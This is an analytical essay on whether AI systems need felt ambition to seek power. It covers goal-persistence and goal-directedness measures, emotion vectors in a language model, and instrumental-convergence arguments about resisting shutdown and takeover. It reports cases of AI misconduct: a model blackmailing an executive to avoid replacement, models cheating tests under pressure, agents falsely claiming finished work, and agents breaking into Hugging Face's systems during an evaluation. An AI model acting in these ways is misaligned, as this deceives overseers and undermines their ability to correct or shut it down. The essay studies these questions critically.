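Wanting a goal and persistently pursuing it do not always go together, so two of the sceptics' premises need examining. The first is that felt desire sustains the pursuit of power in people, and the second is that nothing else could sustain it in an AI system. To assess them, it helps to ask first what felt ambition does for a person and whether something without feelings could serve the same functions.

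### What felt ambition does

For example, a town councillor's ambition to be a minister gives her the energy to read committee papers after a day's work. It makes her notice that the local member of parliament is about to retire, makes the dull evenings and hostile newspaper articles bearable, and gets her to stand again after she loses. Once she is a minister, it makes her think about becoming prime minister.

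An AI agent runs on electricity, and a control loop can keep it working all night by calling the model repeatedly. But a person's energy affects how thoroughly she works as well as how long, and the loop doesn't make the model thorough, so the agent can still do every step carelessly.

Noticing opportunities depends on attention, which emotions strongly influence. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that emotions determine what people treat as relevant and reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention to threats and speeds up decisions about them. A program can similarly pick out what is relevant by comparing its inputs with a written goal, provided that it keeps track of the goal. Language models differ widely in this. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans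 that models wrote while playing Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Google's Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Anthropic's Claude in 3.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. This is only weak evidence that keeping track of the objective helps, because Gemini mentioned it most often when it was already close to winning.

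Ambition makes hardships bearable, but an AI agent may not face the same ones. It doesn't miss its children's bedtime or dread a bad newspaper article. If it does have costs, such as the price of computing time, a designer can program it to weigh them against the value of the goal. Training may also leave a model with a tendency that could limit its persistence in a similar way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with a job that calls for patience. They compare this to how an animal trades off a goal against saving energy.

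Simply trying again after a failure is easy to automate. A program can be set to rerun until a test passes, and it will restart after its ten-thousandth failure just as it does after its first. But this rule can't judge whether another attempt is worthwhile, or make that attempt better. To do that, a system has to estimate its chances and keep track of what worked, and neither obviously requires a feeling. According to Morton and Paul, much of human persistence already depends on how people weigh evidence about their chances.

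Generating the next aim looks harder. One mechanism is a long-term goal that the system divides into steps, so that finishing one step brings up the next. Another is a goal with no end point, such as raising a company's profits. A third is to let the model choose its own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They adapted a game in which 175 people had chosen which of six potions to brew and tried to work out the recipes, some with two ingredients and others with four. After 144 free choices, people took a surprise test on all the potions. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so they learned mostly for its own sake.

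People tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B chose the easier potions more often than people did, and most models were also more likely to choose the same potion again. GPT-5 and Qwen3 brewed more potions correctly than people during the free choices but did worse on the test, because they had kept making what they already knew how to make. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, explored about as people did and scored nearly perfectly on the potions it had been free to choose. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to act like human participants, made little difference overall.

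Most of these models therefore settled for a success they already had, which is nearly the opposite of ambition. But Gemini's result suggests that not all language models do this, and a six-potion game with nothing at stake is very different from a career. A user or a scaffold can also give a model its next goal, and then it matters little what the model would have chosen.

### Functional goal persistence

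Functional goal persistence is the term for the outward result of these jobs. A system has it if it returns to a goal after an interruption, tries other means when something blocks the current ones, and stops when it has met the goal. The requirement to try other means excludes a wind-up toy that walks into a wall and keeps walking, and the requirement to stop excludes a machine that repeats an action regardless of the result. The definition leaves out feeling so that whether a system persists stays a separate question from whether it feels anything.

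A chess program shows all three marks of persistence within a game. If someone switches it off overnight, it will carry on in the morning, because the position on the board holds nearly everything it needs. When its opponent blocks an attack, it looks for another, and it stops at checkmate. Between games it has no persistence, since it doesn't look for opponents or try to stop anyone from uninstalling it. A system can therefore show all three marks without seeking power if its goal is limited to something like a chess game.

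A company can pursue its business for a century, through strikes, recessions and complete changes of staff. It returns to work after interruptions and changes its products when the old ones stop selling. Companies and other organisations are weakest at stopping. The American charity now called March of Dimes began in 1938 to fight polio, and turned to birth defects when vaccination had largely beaten the disease. Outsiders can't always tell from behaviour alone whether an organisation like this failed to stop when it met its goal or had a wider goal all along. An organisation isn't a clean example of persistence without feeling, because its employees have feelings. But it does show that a pursuit can last longer than any one person's ambition if salaries, rules and records keep bringing new people to it.

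Feeling ambition, even intensely, isn't enough to make a person pursue a goal. Someone might spend 20 years imagining his first speech as prime minister without ever joining a party or doing anything else to win the office.

The tired official is the hardest case for the sceptics. She stopped wanting to advance long ago, but she comes back to the same reform after every change of government, redrafts it when the finance ministry objects, and retires when it becomes law. She pursues a goal persistently without feeling ambition. A sceptic can reply that she also feels duty, but this broadens the premise and so weakens the argument, as it did for the chief executive who wanted to do a good job for his shareholders.

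Whether an AI agent can return to a goal after an interruption also depends on several things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists kinds of persistence that an agent may have or lack separately, including the ability to pause and resume a task, memory of earlier encounters, skills saved as reusable programs, and permission to act after the original conversation has ended. An agent that remembers its work well still can't resume it if the password it needs has expired. Lasting permission, which people grant, may matter most for pursuing power.

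Agents can also stop too soon. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found agents quitting early or claiming to have finished work they hadn't in jobs that required a set number of items.

### Whether a persistent system has a goal

Some philosophers would object that a chess program has no goal to persist in. Daniel Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and checks whether this predicts its behavior. If it reliably does, then on Dennett's view the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. Anyone trying to beat a good chess program does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules.

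*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies a similar view to language models. Its main example is a model that introduces a new name and uses it to refer to something. This is easier to explain by the model's beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of its program, and on this view that is direct evidence that the model has such states. The view doesn't require the model to be conscious.

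One difficulty with Dennett's position is that engineers can often tell from a system's design that it will pursue a goal, before anyone has seen it act. A system's internals therefore seem to matter as well as its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, asking whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act.

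The opposing view is that wanting requires feeling. Suppose a man says he wants to be a minister, but the thought gives him no pleasure and he isn't disappointed when someone else gets the job. Most people would doubt that he wants it. The view also fits McClelland's theory that a motive is a preference for a certain kind of pleasure, which implies that a system incapable of pleasure couldn't have a need for power. But this only determines whether to call a system's behaviour wanting. A system that took every step toward becoming a minister would be just as much of a rival to the other candidates either way.

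In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman distinguished intention from desire. A desire for a drink gives someone a reason to buy one, and he may reasonably decide not to. If he intends to buy one, the matter is settled unless he has a reason to reconsider. Intentions also lead to further intentions, such as finding a shop and bringing some money. Bratman says that intentions have inertia, which describes the tired official well. She decided on the reform years ago and doesn't reconsider it every morning, however she feels.

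Software can imitate this fairly directly. A scaffold can store a plan in a file, put it back into the model's context window at every step, and tell the model to reconsider only under stated conditions. Whether that produces anything like inertia depends on how the model responds each time it reads the plan, and a new instruction or a distracting document may divert it from the plan. Bratman was describing human minds, and someone who accepts his account can still deny that a file is an intention, but the plan's stability matters more than that question for predicting what an agent will do next month.

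### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse can see the cheese and walks toward it 80% of the time.

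An observer who knows nothing about the mouse's goal would give each direction a probability of one half. The average logarithm of that prediction is ln(0.5) = −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after the cheese, but imperfectly, can predict that it will go the right way 80% of the time. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50. The measure is the improvement:

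−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. They prove that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

The score has some odd features as a measure of drive. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally far from accidental. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, so a task can produce a high score just because it is long. The most serious problem is that the score does not separate effort from ability. A mouse that did its best but went the right way only 60% of the time, because it had a poor sense of smell, would score only 0.02.

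Everitt, who also worked on that measure, and his later colleagues tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give a 15 cm tower, and full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm. If the model builds a 16 cm tower, it scores one half. A model that makes full use of its ability scores one, even if it is clumsy.

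The difficult part is estimating how well the model would do if it used its full ability. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts, tested the model on each part alone, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had alone. In the tower task, the model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement had an error of about 10%, so the obvious way to find the tallest blocks was to measure each one several times.

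All eight models measured blocks less often when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most did worse as a result. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead and built a poor tower. A control loop can keep a model running all night, but it can't prevent this kind of carelessness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when it was part of a larger one.

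The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly on a test in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model rather than the task. They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

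These results come from early-2025 models working with blocks, without an elaborate scaffold. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because they kept inventing the environment's replies. The method also assumes that a model makes its full effort on the small tasks. If it makes less than full effort there too, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The scores concern only the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was pursuing something else.

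A third approach is to look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. They trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a map of where the model took itself and the goal to be. The map was rough, but on average 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the map. Those moves look more like mistakes about the maze than failures to pursue the goal. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the real maze still predicted the model's moves somewhat better overall than the map did, and altering the internal activity didn't reliably change the moves.

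Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some mazes. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. So something like an attraction that nobody designed can pull a model away from its assigned goal.

### Emotion concepts inside language models

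If feelings do particular jobs in people, a language model might contain something that does some of the same jobs. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then fed the stories back in and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they took the average activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector. They could then add this vector to the model's activity while it ran, a technique known as steering, and see what changed.

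Steering changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to increase its chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

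Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a programming task with a time limit that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and subsided once the tests had passed. Steering the model toward "desperate" made it cheat more often, and steering it toward "calm" made it cheat less. In some runs where the "desperate" pattern was strengthened, the model's written reasoning stayed composed while it cheated.

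In another test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible for replacing it was having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" raised the early version's rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" reduced it to zero. Moderate steering toward anger also increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. The paper also found that steering changed the behaviour of much smaller models.

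That last result resembles what rage does to a schemer, which is a reason to doubt that more intense emotion would make an AI system better at gaining power. The cheating result is closer to persistence, since the model tried another method when blocked, but it also gave up on writing a working program and aimed to pass the tests instead. Both experiments measured what the model did under pressure, but the sceptics' premises are about whether it would keep working for longer, which neither experiment measured.

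Researchers also disagree about what the patterns represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that simple averages of word associations, with no language model to process the text, can identify the emotion in a passage that never names it. Being able to read emotions off a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model contains more than a kind of dictionary. The steering results are better evidence, because changing the patterns changes how often a model resorts to blackmail, which means they are at least part of what drives its behaviour. Another test also gives better evidence. A user reported taking a painkiller, and the "afraid" pattern rose as the dose became dangerous, though nothing else in the message changed.

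Goldenberg and Gross accept that emotion patterns influence what the model writes but deny that this amounts to emotion. They argue that a person's emotion temporarily changes how the mind works, by narrowing attention, speeding up decisions and shifting motivation. In a language model, they say, the steps of the computation stay the same whichever pattern is active, and an emotion pattern affects the output in the same way as any other feature of the text. They would change their minds if someone showed sustained changes in attention, speed and response across the system.

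How long the patterns last matters more for ambition than for fear. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity. The patterns mostly reflect what is relevant to the current or next few words. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may go back to reflecting the assistant's at the end. An emotional state might still carry over when the model looks back at earlier text where a pattern was active, but only while that text stays in the context window. A councillor can want to be a minister through 20 years of other work, but nothing in these experiments lasts like that unless someone stores it outside the model.

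None of this work settles whether language models feel anything. Anthropic says so about its own results, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the strongest current evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. The evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for wouldn't settle it either, because they don't think an emotion has to involve conscious feeling.

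## Whether goals alone give an agent reason to seek power

The sceptics' fourth premise is that, without felt desires, nothing would keep an AI system at a long pursuit. The best-known challenge is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which does not depend on feelings. If survival and resources help with almost any final goal, an AI system might seek power the way most people seek money, as a means to its other goals.

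### How a harmless goal could lead to power

The thesis comes mainly from two papers, Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Suppose an AI system's only final goal is to catalogue as many of the world's moths as it can. For the argument to apply, the system must rank outcomes, in this case by the number of moths catalogued. It must also choose the actions it expects to lead to the highest-ranked outcomes, but it does not need to enjoy anything.

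The next premise is that some things are useful for nearly every goal. A system whose goal is to catalogue moths can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on. More money and computing power would let it work faster, and better information would help it find rare species. If its owners changed its goal to cataloguing beetles, it would catalogue fewer moths, so it has a reason to prevent that change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that many, if not all, of these instrumental goals are ways of seeking power, because they increase an agent's ability to get the outcomes it wants.

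Bostrom then infers from the usefulness of such means that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

None of the argument's premises mentions emotion. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives", but he derives them from the agent's goals, much as a chess program's tendency to protect its queen follows from its aim of winning. The word describes what an agent tends to choose. It doesn't cover whether the agent would keep going for long, which is what the sceptics doubt.

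Some of the sceptics' arguments therefore don't address the thesis. Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't supply goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He argues that power will be useful whatever the goal is, even if it concerns moths.

Heylighen's example of an AI that would do nothing to end a power cut is more relevant. If the electricity supply really plays no part in the system's decisions, the system doesn't choose its actions by everything that affects its goal, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument would apply to a system that planned a year's cataloguing and took its electricity supply into account.

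### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to replace the informal claim about "most goals" with a proof. In a simple example, an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If chance sets the value of each outcome to the agent, independently and in the same way, with no ties, then each of the four has one chance in four of being the best. Three of them are available only if the agent stays on, so in three cases out of four it must stay on to get its best outcome. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, this would be true in 99 cases out of 100.

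Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that the values are independent, because they start with any set of values and count the ways of rearranging it. Suppose being off is worth 10 to the agent, and A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 1. This agent would choose to be switched off. But those four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and being off gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent would do better to stay on. This is the sense in which "most" goals favour staying on.

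They define the power of a position, s, as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward the agent would collect from that position onward if it always made the best choice, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being there. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. The agent multiplies each reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step until the reward arrives, so a higher γ means more patience. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

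In the small case, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays for good in whichever outcome it reaches, the formula reduces to the average value of the best available outcome. That average is 0.75 if the agent stays on and 0.5 if it is off.

Turner and colleagues prove two main results, both of which hold however patient the agent is. First, if one position offers a copy of all the options that another offers, it gives at least as much power under most rearrangements of the agent's values. Second, if two actions lead to separate sets of options and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set is at least as likely to be the best one under most rearrangements.

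The results describe optimal policies, meaning the best possible rules for choosing, rather than what a trained system, with its habits and errors, would do. They also assume that the agent's goal is to collect rewards that depend on its situation and add up over time. The most important assumption is that an agent is as likely to have a rearranged version of a goal as the original. Developers try hard to make this false. Suppose they made being off relatively attractive, with its value spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the values of A, B and C spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. Staying on would then lead to the best outcome only 37.5% of the time.

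The count also includes agents that only slightly prefer to stay on. If all four values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 75% of agents would do better by resisting the off switch when resisting loses them nothing. That share falls to 55% if resisting lowers the value they get by 0.2, and to 27% if resisting lowers it by 0.5.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Of their claims, this one matters most to the fear that AI systems would take power from people.

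### From useful, to pursued, to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs a much stronger claim than the one its defenders usually state. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them.
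- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

He doesn't contest Goal Realization, but he objects to the step from it to Goal Pursuit because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

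The best reply is that scruples are part of an agent's goals. In Tarsney's framework, a final goal is a ranking of all possible outcomes, so an agent that hates to see people robbed ranks outcomes with robbery low. An agent might also object to the act of seeking power, whatever the outcome. But Tarsney suggests that, if nothing is known about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The two would cancel out, and power's usefulness would still favor seeking it.

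This works only if people don't know the agent's goals. Anyone who knows Thorstad can predict that he won't rob the bank, and developers know something about the systems they train. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

Thorstad's objection to the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about degree. He argues that most people pursue money by working, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world, which most would find unappealing. LeCun has a similar view of the smartest humans.

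Defenders of the step often answer that training may go wrong and give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Thorstad agrees that this happens. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But nobody would fear a system whose unintended goal was to value green tea slightly too much. Thorstad argues that the catastrophic claim requires a system that puts far too little weight on the harm of disempowering people, or values something else so highly that the gains outweigh that harm.

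Thorstad thinks that language models are less likely than simple programs to go badly wrong, because they understand what people mean. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused, and explained that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm.

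That is weak evidence of what a model would do, because a model can describe the right action and then not take it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its measurements in the block-building tests. Thorstad also says that a system trained on huge amounts of text is unlikely to collect useless keys, but the language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes sometimes collected them. These errors are too small to establish the catastrophic claim, which still has the least support of the three.

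Tarsney responds to doubts about how many agents would seek power by arguing that a few might be enough. He writes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent showing such tendencies would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how far the agent would go to gain power.

### Whether counting goals predicts what an agent does

Thorstad raises three difficulties with using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to supply the missing support. The first is that a tendency to avoid being switched off is not the same as a wish to disempower anyone. This tendency would make an AI system that was already trying to take over harder to stop, but it wouldn't explain why the system was trying to take over.

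He also asks what would happen if the single "off" outcome were replaced with a large set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Once inside, the agent could move freely between these states but never leave. In the small case, suppose Dreamland had ten states, in each of which the agent counted a different flock of sheep. There would then be 13 outcomes, and the best would be in Dreamland about 77% of the time.

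If that reasoning is sound, developers could make AI systems safe by offering them enough sheep. If it is unsound because any sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, then it is hard to learn anything from counting being switched off as one outcome. An argument that depends on the number of outcomes therefore needs a rule for counting them.

Tarsney's argument about survival avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on counting. Staying on effectively includes the option of being off, since an agent that stays on can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if someone had switched it off. It can also do other things. By the same reasoning, an agent that could count sheep without entering Dreamland would lose nothing by staying outside. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. If the operators would react badly to a machine that refused to switch off, the agent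 couldn't get the same result by staying on and doing nothing.

Thorstad's last objection is that we learn little about the values an agent has, or could easily have had, by rearranging them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think only luck has kept him from being one. If he added blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He thinks an AI system with some ability to learn morality is in a similar position, even if that ability and its training are imperfect.

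Alexander Turner, the lead researcher on the theorem, makes a related argument in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He argues that the thesis always depends on how an AI system turns its goals into plans. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The building prevents him from having both, but only his own tastes determine which he gets. Similarly, the world determines how much less likely a safe plan is to succeed than a dangerous one, but whether an AI system accepts the lower chance of success depends on the system.

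Turner is responding to Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, who argues that the danger lies in very ambitious tasks themselves. Bensinger thinks that if someone picked a random plan from all those that would achieve a feat such as emulating a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Turner replies that AI systems don't pick plans at random, and that an AI that is averse to lying will choose different plans from one that hates people.

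A commenter on Turner's post defends counting with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by a sliding door. In almost every arrangement of the particles, neither side holds more than 55% of them, so a person who closes the door will almost certainly not trap more than that on either side. Someone could in principle do it by tracking the particles and moving the door fast enough, but that doesn't make it likely.

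The commenter leaves open whether AI is like the gas. Counting works for the gas because nothing steers its particles, whereas training is meant to steer an AI system's goals. The analogy therefore fits better for the parts of those goals that training fails to control. Nobody has measured how large those parts are, and counting goals can't show it.

### When options can't be ranked by power

Tarsney tries to preserve what is right about the thesis in a more general form. He imagines an agent that has random final goals and maximises expected utility, which means that for each option it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. The values can have almost any pattern, provided that no outcome is favoured in advance and the agent isn't indifferent between all of them.

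He then treats power as the ability to choose from a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent that can only toss a coin to decide between A and B has one lottery. If it can also choose A outright, it has more power. He compares four ways of making "wider range" exact:

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the random agent is to choose it |
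|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other position offers, and more | More likely than not |
| The same, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Practically certain |
| A range that would include the other's if some outcomes swapped places | At least as likely as not |
| The same, after swapping, with room to shift the odds in every direction | More likely than not |

Extra money, energy or computing power might put an agent in the second row, because it could use them to improve its chances of achieving nearly any goal. Free information fits a looser form of the first definition, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

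The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that the thesis can become trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your goals effectively without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still have consequences. In the second row, for instance, the agent will always accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the more powerful position. But such clear comparisons are rare, because almost every real choice opens some possibilities and closes others.

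He proves that no definition of power can avoid this. Suppose an agent has to choose between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In one position, it can veto any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can give any one outcome a 50% chance, leaving the rest with a one-in-six chance each.

An easy-to-please agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0. With the veto, it is sure to get an outcome it values at 1. Without the veto, it has a one in six chance of getting the outcome it values at 0, so its expected utility is 5/6. A hard-to-please agent values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its chance of getting that outcome is one in three with the veto and one in two without it.

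So the easily pleased agent prefers the veto and the other agent doesn't. Knowing which position is more powerful doesn't help us predict the choice unless we also know something about the agent's goals. Similarly, a person who mainly wants to avoid disaster might value a seat on a committee that can block things, while a person with one great project would rather have a budget.

### Absolute power and the presence of other agents

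The gap in the ranking matters less as an agent gets close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With absolute power, the agent in the previous example could pick its favourite outcome, whether it was easy or hard to please. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Absolute power is probably impossible, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive.

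The thesis should therefore predict more about an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one competing with many rivals. Tarsney notes that even the most powerful people today can't get anything like absolute power, and that pursuing power usually carries great risks and rules out attractive options, such as a quiet private life. An agent may also turn down a chance of near-absolute power if its prospects are already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much.

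In Carlsmith's terms, the more an AI system's abilities exceed everyone else's, the more its situation would be like finding a billion-dollar cheque in the street.

One agent can gain power without others losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, gaining power means taking at least some from others. Whether an AI system would want to disempower people therefore depends partly on how far its goals conflict with theirs.

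Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would do. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also want to keep its options open without trying to make them as secure as possible.

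The first point is weaker, since an agent with control over people could still choose to deal with them. His second point is harder to answer, because the fear of AI takeover depends on the agent doing everything it can to secure its options. Gallow concludes more broadly that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming something substantial about what they are like and what they want.

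In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a LessWrong post, Arepo (2026) goes further, arguing that writers have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, also suspects that nobody can repair the definition. Tarsney's exact definitions, and the theorems he proves from them, are evidence against this suspicion. But those definitions often can't rank an agent's options, which supports Arepo's complaint that instrumental convergence is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave.

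Arepo also objects to how people have applied the idea to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026 during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation would score them. Gaining access does look like an instrumental goal here, since the agents took access that nobody had offered them in order to achieve something else. But doing well on a test is one particular goal, and we can learn little from the attack about agents with most other goals.

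### A reason to seek power is not yet persistence

Even if the instrumental convergence thesis is right, it doesn't follow that an agent would keep seeking power for years. Someone who has a goal and believes that a certain means is necessary, but doesn't intend to take it, is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to become consistent again. The person can decide to take the means, give up the goal, or stop believing that the means is necessary. Instrumental convergence makes the first look natural, but a student who gives up physics because she doesn't want to learn the mathematics is consistent too.

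Bostrom and Omohundro answer that an agent has a reason to protect its goals from change. On this view, an agent that catalogues moths should resist being changed into one that catalogues beetles. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby failing to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has that goal.

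A defender can reply that just before the change, the agent still has the goal and can foresee that fewer moths will be catalogued afterwards. This gives it a reason to resist if it thinks ahead and cares about moths it won't be around to catalogue. A system that cares only about doing well at whatever goal it currently has would have no such reason. How much an agent protects its goals therefore depends on what the goals are.

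The theorems assume perfectly persistent agents, so they don't resolve the sceptics' doubt that AI systems would be persistent. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their values won't change and that they will go on maximising expected utility in every later choice. Optimal policies, in the sense that Turner and colleagues use, never forget the goal, do a step carelessly or give up after a defeat, but a real AI agent may do all three.

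One argument for expecting something like this persistence is that inconsistent preferences can waste an agent's resources. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace argues that such losses can affect an AI system partly by giving it an incentive to reform its own preferences. Developers might also select against systems that waste resources in this way. Tarsney doubts this shows that any well-trained agent will maximise expected utility. Pressure toward consistency could also produce a system that consistently does a small job and stops.

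The argument from goals shows that an AI system can have a reason to seek power without feeling ambition. That reason can be weak or outweighed by other goals, and its strength depends on how far ahead the agent's goals reach and how likely the agent is to succeed. To keep acting on it for years, an agent would also have to keep its final goal, notice when power would serve that goal, and try again after failing. Having a goal doesn't guarantee any of these.

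## How far into the future an agent's goals must reach

An agent that sees power as useful still needs a reason to spend years getting it. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future that it would have time to gain power and benefit from using it. Its goal must be one that it can't soon achieve without power, and seeking power must look better to it than the alternatives. A very capable AI system could fail to meet any of these conditions.

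### Goal horizon and task time horizon

An agent's goal horizon is how far into the future it tries to influence outcomes. This can be much longer or shorter than its current task takes. A man who takes five minutes to fill in a pension form has a goal horizon of decades, while a contractor who spends a year digging a tunnel but cares only about Friday's pay has a goal horizon of a week at most.

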